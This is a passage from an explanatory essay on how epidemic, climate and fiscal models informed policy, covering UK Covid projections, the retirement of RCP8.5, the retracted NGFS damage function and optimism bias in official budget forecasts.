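Where Imperial's Report 9 assumed strict measures, its projections were too low. The Covid Inquiry's figures imply that about 48,000 people died in England alone by July 1, 2020, more than five times the 8,700 deaths that Report 9 gave for its stricter scenario. Edeling and colleagues found that the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, and concluded that the real one must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, write that Imperial's model turned out to have "wildly exaggerated"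 outcomes such as daily deaths. Nobody can show this for the projection of 510,000 deaths, because it assumed that Britain would take no measures, and Britain did take them.

### The slide of October 31, 2020

In the autumn of 2020, officials wanted a new reasonable worst case so that departments could plan for the winter. Four modelling groups produced draft scenarios. On October 31, when Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, the government's advisers showed these scenarios on a slide at the televised press conference. In the most pessimistic one, deaths reached about 4,000 a day. According to *Chapter 5* of an official UK government review of the pandemic, many news outlets focused on that scenario rather than the other three.

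The curve of projected winter deaths was already out of date. Officials could have noticed by comparing its figures for the weeks since the modellers made it with the actual deaths in those weeks. The UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for using such figures in public without promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind them.

The slide was also a poor argument for a lockdown, because the drafts showed what could happen without countermeasures and were meant for deciding how many beds and staff to have ready. SPI-M-O had better evidence for the lockdown decision, which was alarming enough and much easier to defend. It combined several models to extend current trends a few weeks ahead, and found that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring unless policy or behaviour changed.

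When deaths did not reach 4,000 a day, newspapers and politicians blamed the modellers, although other people had chosen to show a planning draft on television. Ferguson told the Inquiry that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

### The Omicron projections of December 2021

A year later, ministers had to decide whether England needed more than "Plan B", a set of fairly mild measures that included masks and working from home. Infections with the new Omicron variant were growing at a rate of about 0.4 a day, which means they rose by about half every day (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5) and about 16-fold every week. If ministers waited for hospitals to fill, they would be too late to lower the peak much.

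Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick simulated Plan B and two stricter alternatives, which resembled the rules in force at stages of England's exit from lockdown in the spring of 2021. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarized the results for England:

| Measures | Hospital admissions per day at peak | Deaths per day at peak |
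|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Similar to April 2021 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Similar to March 2021, while in force | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

A note above the table warned that the figures were "not forecasts or predictions". The range of 600 to 6,000 covered scenarios from two teams with different assumptions about the virus and the vaccines. It was not a confidence interval, and nobody had worked out how likely any of the scenarios was. *Beware the modellers bearing bad news* (2021), a hostile opinion piece in spiked, made the fair complaint that the range was huge.

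England kept Plan B and added few measures. Deaths, averaged over a week, peaked at fewer than 300 a day, less than half the bottom of the range. Even so, the Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) reports that 30,000 people in the UK died with Covid in the later Omicron wave.

Modellers often reply to such comparisons that a conditional projection is not a forecast. This is a good defence of Report 9's 510,000, because the country did not meet the condition. It is a much weaker defence of the Omicron table, because the table's main condition was that England would add nothing to Plan B, and England added very little. The table's error must therefore lie mostly in its other assumptions.

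The projections assumed, among other things, that people would behave as they had before under similar rules. SPI-M-O warned that people might cut their contacts without being told to, and some probably did, partly because of such projections.

The other important assumption was Omicron's severity. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) explains that LSHTM assumed Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta, the previous variant. Warwick tried severities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of Delta's. A lower figure could also mean that boosters worked better. The published table used Warwick's 20% and 50% scenarios but not its 10% scenario. Even at 20%, Warwick projected 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day at the peak.

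Advice on Omicron released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) stated with high confidence that severity would affect hospital admissions much less than the variant's ability to spread and to evade immunity. Modellers probably reasoned that if Omicron put half as many infected people in hospital, two more days of growth would cancel the benefit. This reasoning holds only while infections keep doubling, because once they peak, halving the severity halves admissions.

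A later SPI-M-O statement, also in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence (2025), reported that a much smaller share of infected care-home residents were dying than in earlier waves. It attributed this to Omicron's lower severity and to the vaccines.

On December 19 the modellers wrote that they could not assign probabilities to the different outcomes, and advised against relying on the precise numbers. They also warned that waiting might not bring better evidence. By December 22 they had early estimates of Omicron's severity from South Africa, Scotland and England, but SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) still called precise estimates extremely difficult to produce.

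Some of the modellers' caution was lost before their findings reached ministers. SPI-M-O wrote that scenarios with only Plan B "generally" led to peaks of at least 3,000 admissions a day. In the *SAGE 99 Minute*, the record of SAGE's discussion, modelling "indicates a peak of at least 3,000". The minute kept the Plan B condition but omitted "generally", which had allowed for milder scenarios.

The modellers' own statement also included a forecast, despite the description "not forecasts". The modellers judged it "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the statement's scale, that England would have 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. Readers could easily confuse forecasts and scenarios that appeared on the same page.

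### Who chooses the scenarios?

Critics asked why the Omicron scenarios gave so little attention to the chance that the variant was mild. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, explained publicly that modellers mostly model what officials ask them to. A minister who asks which restrictions would keep hospitals from overflowing will therefore receive scenarios in which hospitals are about to overflow. Officials have little to ask about a scenario that needs no restrictions, so the minister may never see the mild one.

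The Inquiry's evidence supports Medley only in part. Hallett quotes Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying that SPI-M-O was "overwhelmed by requests to model different and very specific scenarios". Officials also supplied some of the assumptions, such as how fast the vaccination programme would go. But much of SPI-M-O's work was uncommissioned. Its members often brought their own analyses to the committee, so they could have given a mild scenario more prominence without being asked.

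Modellers can also narrow ministers' options by guessing what they will accept. John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020, because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers therefore had less evidence about the policy they adopted a few weeks later. The guesswork made the advice too timid in this case, though critics found the Omicron scenarios too alarming.

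The wording of a question can also keep a minister from seeing alternatives. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (Silva, Del Valle and Plank, 2025) points out that a comparison between open and closed schools leaves out other options, such as keeping schools open while closing bars and restaurants.

Commissioning improved during the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, officials began to sort and track requests centrally, and from December the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings. The most successful commission came in early 2021, when ministers wanted to know how to end the lockdown. The modellers could not predict how well vaccines would work or how quickly people would start to mix again, but they showed that both would matter a great deal. They therefore recommended lifting restrictions when the data met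 certain conditions, not on fixed dates. They also expected a large wave of infections as restrictions ended, whatever the government did. According to the UK government, these findings proved correct.

### What the Covid Inquiry found

Hallett concluded in November 2025 that SAGE had worked well overall, but that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast and a scenario. Vallance wrote in his diary in June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and a month later that Johnson couldn't grasp doubling times. A senior civil servant told the Inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

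SPI-M-O tried to help by writing explanatory papers, briefing journalists and lending two of its members to the Taskforce. Ministers had little time to take any of this in. Plus' *What makes a modelling paper useful for policy?*, a report on a 2023 workshop of modellers and officials, advises modellers to assume that a minister has less than 15 minutes.

Hallett also defended the practice of giving ministers a single agreed view. Medley estimated that agreeing on it took two days at most. That delay usually mattered little, although Omicron infections doubled in two days. The more serious problem was that the minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards particular policies. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister given several opinions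 would ask which one to believe and end up following one person's view.

Both objections are reasonable, and Hallett proposes keeping the agreed view but adding to it. She wants future minutes to record how confident the group is, what drives the uncertainty and what the options are. Confidence ratings alone would not have been enough for Omicron, because the misleading advice about severity was rated high confidence. It would have been more useful to explain what that confidence depended on.

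Modellers got little feedback, partly because Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, did not report government discussions to SAGE. This protected SAGE's independence but made it harder for modellers to find out that ministers had misread a chart. Hallett recommends that officials give advisers regular feedback.

### The 23,000 lives

The Inquiry's most widely reported number also came from a model. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) said "modelling shows" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after March 16, 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. The summary of the report said that modelling had "established" this. The Inquiry therefore presented a model's output as fact, although it had criticised ministers for reading scenarios as predictions.

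The figure comes from an Imperial study and from Ferguson's evidence, which put the reduction in deaths at 48%. UnHerd (2025) objected that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, longstanding critics of the lockdowns, complained that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as settled history.

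In its February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation did not question the Inquiry's conclusions but agreed that the summary overstated their certainty. It also found that the Inquiry had credited the whole modelled effect to the March 23 lockdown, although Ferguson had confirmed that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 by a week.

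A simplified example shows how much a week's delay in locking down can matter. Suppose infections double every 7 days under voluntary measures, and total deaths are proportional to the number of infections on the day the lockdown begins. If there were 100,000 infections on March 16, there would be 200,000 on March 23, so locking down on March 16 instead of March 23 would halve the deaths.

Suppose the voluntary measures also begin a week earlier, on March 9, when there are 25,000 infections. Infections double once by March 16, so the lockdown begins with 50,000 and deaths fall by three-quarters. That leaves half as many deaths as starting only the lockdown earlier. The real figure of 23,000 may therefore overstate what an earlier lockdown would have achieved by itself.

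In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive, and that the main report had used more careful words such as "estimated" and "could have". He noted that the Imperial paper had not made clear that it also moved the voluntary measures. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

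That finding is more secure than the number, because infections were rising quickly in mid-March and almost any model in which lockdowns reduce contacts will show fewer first-wave deaths from an earlier lockdown. The size of the reduction depends much more on the assumptions. The summary could have given both the number and its condition in one sentence: "One model estimates that starting the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier would have roughly halved deaths in England's first wave."

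## What happened when regulators relied on high-end climate projections?

Readers could compare the Omicron scenarios with the outcome within weeks. Climate projections run to 2100, so people can misread one for years before the outcome shows their mistake. Many researchers treated RCP8.5, an extreme scenario for greenhouse gas emissions, as the expected future. Central banks also built an unusually high estimate of climate damage into their shared scenarios, and the paper that estimate came from was retracted 13 months later.

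### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four pathways for climate models. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that emissions would cause by 2100. Global carbon dioxide emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive. RCP8.5 assumed that these trends would continue, with fast population growth, a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and no climate policy. The IPCC's 2013 report projected about 4.3 °C of warming under RCP8.5 by 2081–2100. A 2017 successor, SSP5-8.5, gave a similar figure.

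McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that RCP8.5 stood at roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then in the literature, which assume that governments do nothing about the climate. The percentile is a rank among published scenarios, not a probability, but it shows that most modellers expected lower emissions even without climate policy. Some baselines had carbon dioxide emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways.

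"No climate policy" is easily shortened to "business as usual", which most people take to mean what will happen if nothing changes. Many papers used that label for RCP8.5. The scenario contained no arithmetic mistake, but its users turned a projection into a forecast by relabelling it. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

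Two researchers argued in 2017 that such a return to coal was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Others replied that total emissions so far were still consistent with RCP8.5. In *Nature* in 2020, climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Emissions growth had flattened, and over the past decade actual emissions have been closer to RCP4.5.

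Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" exaggerated the danger of warming and later also exaggerated the progress made in avoiding it. Under current policies, the world is heading for about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. If RCP8.5 is the baseline, policy and cheaper technology appear to have prevented about 1.7 °C. Hausfather and his co-authors prefer to compare with the average baseline scenario, which gives about 3.5 °C and reduces the estimated progress to about 0.7 °C.

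### The executive order and the new scenarios

In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Restoring gold-standard science", that listed federal agencies' use of the RCP8.5 climate scenario as one example of the previous government's misleading use of science. According to the order, the scenario assumed more coal than the world could recover, and scientists had warned against presenting it as likely.

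Both statements had support in the scientific literature. But the order criticized agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, which is the use its designers intended. An agency that labels a scenario "higher" and reports its effects has not called it likely. The criticism would have been stronger if the passage had named an agency that had called its scenario likely.

The scientists who design such scenarios then retired the high-end one. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible" because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. They call plausibility a subjective judgement, and decline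 to give the scenarios probabilities because experts disagree on the assumptions needed to calculate them.

The new top scenario, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon their climate policies, countries turn inward and clean technology stalls. Van Vuuren and his co-authors state that it is not business as usual. In High, the world still burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, though less than the estimated total resources. Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices. Part of the executive order's objection therefore also applies to High, in a milder form.

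The April paper used placeholder numbers, and the modellers' final versions were lower. Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, reports that fossil fuel emissions in High fell from 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 to 3,438 billion, compared with 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5. Pielke, who also studied the Red River flood forecast, is a longstanding critic of the way researchers use extreme scenarios. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the final data through a simple climate model. These totals include land use:

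| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | 7,600 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| Medium (current policies) | 2,814 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| Very low | 310 | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |

### Why 4 °C remains possible

The new scenarios assume lower emissions, but scientists are still unsure how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and how much more carbon dioxide warmer soils and oceans will release or fail to absorb. The top of the warming range for the High scenario is 4.4 °C, so the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 is more than 5% if emissions follow that path. Even under the Medium scenario, it is about 3%.

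Warming also continues after 2100 as long as people keep emitting carbon dioxide. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at about 60% under the High scenario and 25% under the Medium scenario. Neither figure measures how likely governments are to follow that scenario.

In *New Global Climate Scenarios*, PBL, the Dutch environmental agency where Van Vuuren works, expects temperatures in the High scenario to reach by about 2150 the levels that researchers used to project for 2100. The agency therefore sees no reason yet to change the climate scenarios that Dutch planners use. This is a legitimate use of an extreme scenario, because an engineer who designs a sea defence to last until 2150 should know whether it would survive 4.5 °C of warming. However, a finance ministry should not budget for the damage at 4.5 °C as an expected cost.

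### Trump's post and the scientists' answer

On May 16, 2026, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Several news outlets repeated the claim that the high-end scenario belonged to the IPCC.

The IPCC answered that it neither produces nor owns scenarios. A separate international project coordinates them, and the IPCC assesses the research that uses them. This is correct but does not address how prominent RCP8.5 became, because the IPCC had used it and its successor for the upper end of its own temperature projections. Van Vuuren gave a better answer, telling McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and had never been a likely outcome.

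Chris Smith, who also co-wrote the new paper, said that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but had become so because of changes in the world since then. Hausfather and colleagues write that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, though they agree that cheaper clean energy has lowered the plausible range. They also find it ironic that Trump mocks the old scenario while rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, since the High scenario describes that kind of future.

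Pielke argues that tens of thousands of studies based on the retired scenarios need careful reconsideration. He would use 2.3 °C to 3.0 °C of warming as the reference range for 2100, and expects some researchers to misuse the High scenario as they misused RCP8.5. Hausfather and his co-authors point out that the IPCC now sees greater risks at any given level of warming than it used to, so lower emissions do not reduce the projected damage at 4 °C.

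Which of them is right depends on what a study claimed. Suppose a study used RCP8.5 to conclude that a region would lose 30% of its wheat at 4.4 °C of warming, and that this would happen by 2090. The 30% loss may still be a good estimate for 4.4 °C, and a planner can use it with a later date or a lower probability. But a ministry that used 30% as its central estimate for the 2090s needs a new study.

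### How a damage function turns warming into lost output

A bank supervisor who has a temperature projection still needs to know how the projected warming would affect borrowers. Damage functions provide this link by estimating the economic loss from a physical change such as a rise in temperature. Governments also use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of emissions.

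The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for its members and commercial banks. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan among the authorities that have used them in stress tests. Those tests used editions before the fifth, which the network published in November 2024. The fifth edition introduced a new damage function from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature* that April.

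Kotz and his co-authors used past records to estimate how regional economic growth changed after unusual temperatures and rainfall. They then applied these estimates to the projected climate and added up the lost growth. The network's previous function considered only average temperature. The new one also covers temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. More importantly, it lets a climate shock reduce growth for up to ten years.

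If b₀ is the effect of one degree of warming on growth in the same year, b₁ the effect a year later, and so on, the total effect on output is roughly:

b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀

Suppose 0.1 °C of warming cuts growth by 0.1 percentage points in the same year. If growth then returns to normal, output stays about 0.1% below where it would have been. If the same cut recurs in each of the next seven years, output ends up 0.8% lower. For a full degree of warming, the loss is about 1% if growth recovers and 8% if the cut recurs, although the damage in the year of the warming is identical.

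NGFS (2024) reported that the projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2–5% in the previous edition to 7–15%, mostly because of these delayed effects. The losses are relative to a world without climate change, and the economy still grows in every scenario. The network also published a wide confidence interval and warned that the function left out adaptation, migration and tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which the climate changes abruptly or irreversibly.

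Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, objected that in the paper's estimates a change in temperature did as much harm seven years later as in the year it happened. He thought such an odd result needed very strong statistical evidence, and he found little. Banks have an interest in lower estimates of climate losses, but anyone with the data can check his objection.

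### One country's data

In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Bearpark and colleagues, who had removed one country at a time from the data. Removing Uzbekistan, whose economic figures contained anomalies, reduced the projected loss of world output by 2100 from 62% to about 23%, close to earlier estimates.

One country can matter this much because averages are sensitive to extreme values. Suppose a hot year cuts growth by 0.2 percentage points in 99 regions, and a faulty record shows output in the hundredth falling by 50%. The average effect is then (99 × 0.2 + 50)/100, or about 0.7 points, which is three and a half times the true figure for the other regions. If the function applies this effect over several years, it repeats the error each year.

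Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* points out that the 62% also came from an RCP8.5 future. Combining a loss that large with RCP8.5 is hard to defend even with perfect data. The emissions scenarios assume that climate change does no harm to the economy, so that other researchers can add the harm later without counting it twice. But the larger the estimated damage, the less plausible the emissions path behind it becomes, because a world that had lost 62% of its output would probably burn much less coal than RCP8.5 assumes.

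Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute, raised a different problem. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic conditions, so they don't provide independent evidence. If 100 regions form ten groups of ten that rise and fall together, the study effectively has ten observations instead of 100, and its margin of error should be about three times as wide. Schötz concluded that the results were not statistically significant after correcting for this correlation.

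Kotz and his co-authors accepted most of the criticism, corrected the Uzbek data and changed their method. Their estimate of lost income by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range around it widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* gives the same new range. The larger fall, from 62% to 23%, is in the estimate for 2100 and comes from removing the Uzbek data without changing anything else.

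Critics suspected the authors had adjusted the method to preserve the result. Hopper called the revision cherry-picked, and the economist Solomon Hsiang told the Washington Post that changing an experiment's setup to get the desired answer is "antithetical to science". The authors said they had changed the method to address the published objections. Their critics had asked for changes, so a new method is not suspicious in itself. But a supervisor could not rely on the 17% figure until other researchers had found something similar with methods chosen in advance.

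Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, because the changes were too large for a correction. Schötz said that the revision still ignored links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that such links weakened with distance, and noted that the new version had not yet been peer reviewed.

### What the central banks did

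The faulty data were an error, and the authors dealt with it openly. The network's slow response is harder to excuse. Schötz had submitted his critique to *Nature* in May 2024, six months before the network adopted the function, though the network may not have known about it. *Nature* put a public warning on the paper the same week the new scenarios came out. According to Hopper, repeating the analysis without Uzbekistan takes about a day.

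NGFS first told users about the critiques in August 2025. It said the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results", which was fair for the central estimate in 2050, but it did not mention the wider range. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when interpreting the figures and repeated that the scenarios were not forecasts, but did not tell them to stop using the affected numbers. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised new long-term scenarios, with an updated method, by the end of 2026.

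The retraction affects only part of the fifth edition. NGFS lists the affected outputs, mainly the estimates of GDP lost to gradual climate change and any totals that include them. A bank can generally keep its results if it used the scenarios to see how a carbon tax would affect its borrowers, or if it used the short-term scenarios or the separate estimates for acute events such as floods. A bank that used the GDP losses from gradual warming has to recalculate them or explain why it did not.

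The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre, has given some users an alternative by publishing a method for putting different damage estimates for 191 economies into the network's scenarios. Pielke names the Congressional Budget Office, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) among the bodies whose work had drawn on the retracted paper. However, citing the paper does not necessarily mean basing a forecast on it. The OBR's *Risks around the estimates of climate damage costs* cites it in the notes to a discussion of uncertainty, alongside work that argues models underestimate the risk.

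Pielke has a good case that the journal, the network and the press were too trusting, since one of the paper's reviewers had found the results hard to believe. But the network's defenders can fairly say that it took the function from a leading journal, published the function's limits and used it to replace one that was probably too optimistic. The lower estimates may still be wrong even though the high one was faulty. Carbon Tracker (2026), a think tank that studies the financial risks of climate change, and the University of Exeter drew on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists and concluded that economic models increasingly understate the danger, because they miss extreme events and shocks that compound each other.

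### Which step adds the most uncertainty

Bank of England staff have since compared the uncertainty about the climate with the uncertainty about its economic effects. In *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?* (November 2026), Somaiya and Holden put the full range of plausible temperatures from all the climate scenarios through a single damage function, which gave losses from nothing to 7% of GDP. They found that the choice of damage function adds more uncertainty than the path of the climate.

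The main reason is that economists disagree about how warming affects an economy. It might lower the level of output, slow its growth, cause occasional catastrophes or do all three. Suppose warming makes output 0.2% lower in the first year. After 75 years, output would still be 0.2% lower if warming affects only the level, but about 14% lower if warming permanently cuts annual growth from 2% to 1.8%. Both theories fit the first year's data, and a few decades of noisy records may not be enough to tell them apart.

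Published functions therefore disagree widely. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* notes that, after climate losses, the world economy could grow by almost 300% according to one study but only 125% according to another. Hopper cites a paper in which 800 reasonable versions of the equation gave results ranging from large gains to large losses.

Supervisors have usually varied the emissions path, which is a smaller source of uncertainty than the damage function. If a stress test uses three emissions paths and one damage function, any error in that function affects all three results. A supervisor with time for only a few runs would learn more by keeping one emissions path and changing the damage function. If a bank survives a 5% loss of output but fails at 15%, the supervisor knows that the result depends on an unsettled economic question, and can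 ask the bank what it would do in the worse case.

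## Where does bias enter between modellers and policy makers, and does openness remove it?

A supervisor who tests banks with a single damage function takes a side in an unsettled economic dispute, probably without meaning to. Modellers and officials make many such choices between the first request for a projection and the minister's decision. The result is biased if the errors tend to fall in one direction, even if nobody intended it. Publishing a model helps outsiders find its mistakes, but some of the most influential choices are judgements on unsettled questions.

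### Five places where bias can enter

Bias can enter through the question officials ask. An official who asks how high a sea wall should be will not get an estimate of what it would cost to move the houses inland. Officials' requests narrowed the pandemic scenarios in a similar way.

Bias can also enter through the choice of model. The US Army Corps of Engineers used a shoreline erosion model called GENESIS to support cost-benefit assessments of beach projects. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the cost-benefit model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well adding sand would work, and it was easy to manipulate in favour of building. Institutions may also keep a model for too long. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) argue in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* that the OBR's forecasting model, which dates from the 1970s, needs an overhaul.

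Modellers then have to fill the model with assumptions. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* quotes the economist John Kay on the British transport ministry's appraisal scheme, which requires estimates of how many people will share a car in 2035 and what their time will be worth in 2053. Other assumptions are value judgements. For example, a £30 million safety barrier that would save 12 lives fails a cost-benefit test if the ministry values a life at £2 million, but passes if the value is £3 million.

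Bias can also enter when someone chooses which results to show. A team that runs forty versions of a model and presents three can mislead even if it describes each of the three honestly. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) write in *The OBR* that there appears to have been selective briefing about the official forecast before the November 2025 Budget. They want the OBR to publish its forecast before the government adds new measures, much as the Dutch forecasting agency does.

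Bias can enter at the last step, the summary for ministers, because a minister who reads only a headline figure can't see the assumptions behind it. In 2020 the World Health Organization projected up to 190,000 Covid-19 deaths in Africa. Saltelli and colleagues traced the figure to a speculative scenario that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, with no evidence for that amount.

Small biases compound. If each of the five steps raises the estimated benefit of a project by 10%, the final figure is 61% too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though a reviewer might find each step defensible.

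### Optimism in official budget forecasts

Budget forecasts are a good place to measure bias, because governments publish them regularly and the outcome is known within a few years. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got:

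| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

When growth fell one point short of the forecast, the budget balance was typically about half a point of GDP worse than forecast. The 1.8 points of missing growth at three years would therefore explain roughly 0.9 points of the budget error, which was 1.5% of GDP.

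Forecast errors normally grow with the horizon, but an unbiased forecaster would err about equally in both directions. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Governments were more optimistic both in booms, which they expected to last, and in slumps, which they expected to end soon. An optimistic forecast lets a government avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. In 2001 the White House forecast ten years of surpluses worth nearly $5 trillion, which helped it win support for tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about $5 trillion.

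Rules against deficits seem to have made the forecasts worse. Euro countries were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, so a finance minister could avoid having to find savings by forecasting 2.9% instead of 3.5%. For every 1% that output was above its trend, the three-year budget forecasts of countries under this rule were too optimistic by about another 0.5% of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* adds that most euro countries with deficits already above 3% predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below the limit.

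Frankel's averages probably exaggerate the usual bias. Many of the European records with three-year forecasts cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis strongly affects their averages. Frankel finds British three-year forecasts too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, but earlier studies he cites, using data up to 2002 and 2004, found that Britain tended to overestimate its deficits. Optimism is also not universal. Hadzivaskov, Ricci and colleagues, in *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, found no general optimism about the budget balance in most of the six countries they studied between 2000 and 2018.

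Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. The crisis can't easily explain why Chile differed from the others, since it hit Chile too. Frankel credits a reform in 2000 that gave independent panels of experts the job of estimating the long-run trends behind the budget, so a finance minister could no longer declare a copper boom permanent.

### What independent forecasters changed

Many countries have since set up independent fiscal institutions, which make or check official forecasts. *Does oversight pay off* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) estimates their effect on forecast errors in 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, using differences in when countries set them up. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years. Errors in revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to shrink, which fits the idea that governments change their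 habits only after sustained scrutiny.

More accurate forecasts can still be biased. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found tentative evidence that forecasts are more accurate in countries with independent fiscal councils, but only "possibly less optimistic". *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (2020) found that official growth forecasts had a pessimistic bias after the European Union tightened its fiscal rules in the early 2010s.

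Britain created the OBR in 2010 because people thought the Treasury had been adjusting its forecasts to get the budget figures it wanted, according to Curtice and colleagues. Torsten Bell told a committee of MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the OBR's main task is to remove the risk of optimism bias. The government says in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's were.

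The OBR's forecasts for five years ahead have still been too optimistic, overestimating annual growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points, Reuters reported in 2025. Its forecasts for one year ahead underestimated growth by 0.4 points, according to MNI. Other British forecasters made both errors too, so political pressure is unlikely to be the main cause. A shared belief that productivity growth would soon recover is a better explanation.

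Borrowing forecasts have a further problem that independence can't solve. IFS's *Chancellors' responses to economic news* found that since 1982–83 British borrowing has exceeded the median forecast three times out of four. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has to assume that the government will do what it says, but governments often announce tight spending plans for later years and then loosen them. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) calls this a frequent source of error. The October 2021 spending review added £39.5 billion to the OBR's forecast of departmental spending.

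In March 2024 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes almost the whole gap to higher spending, partly because of inflation and interest rates and partly because the government raised departmental budgets that autumn. The official forecast is in this respect a projection, conditional on a spending plan that the forecasters may privately doubt. Ministers still set that plan, although they can no longer change the growth figure.

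Curtice and colleagues note that the OBR also relies on analysts in other government departments and negotiates its budget with the Treasury. The Dutch agency with a comparable job has about three times as many staff.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

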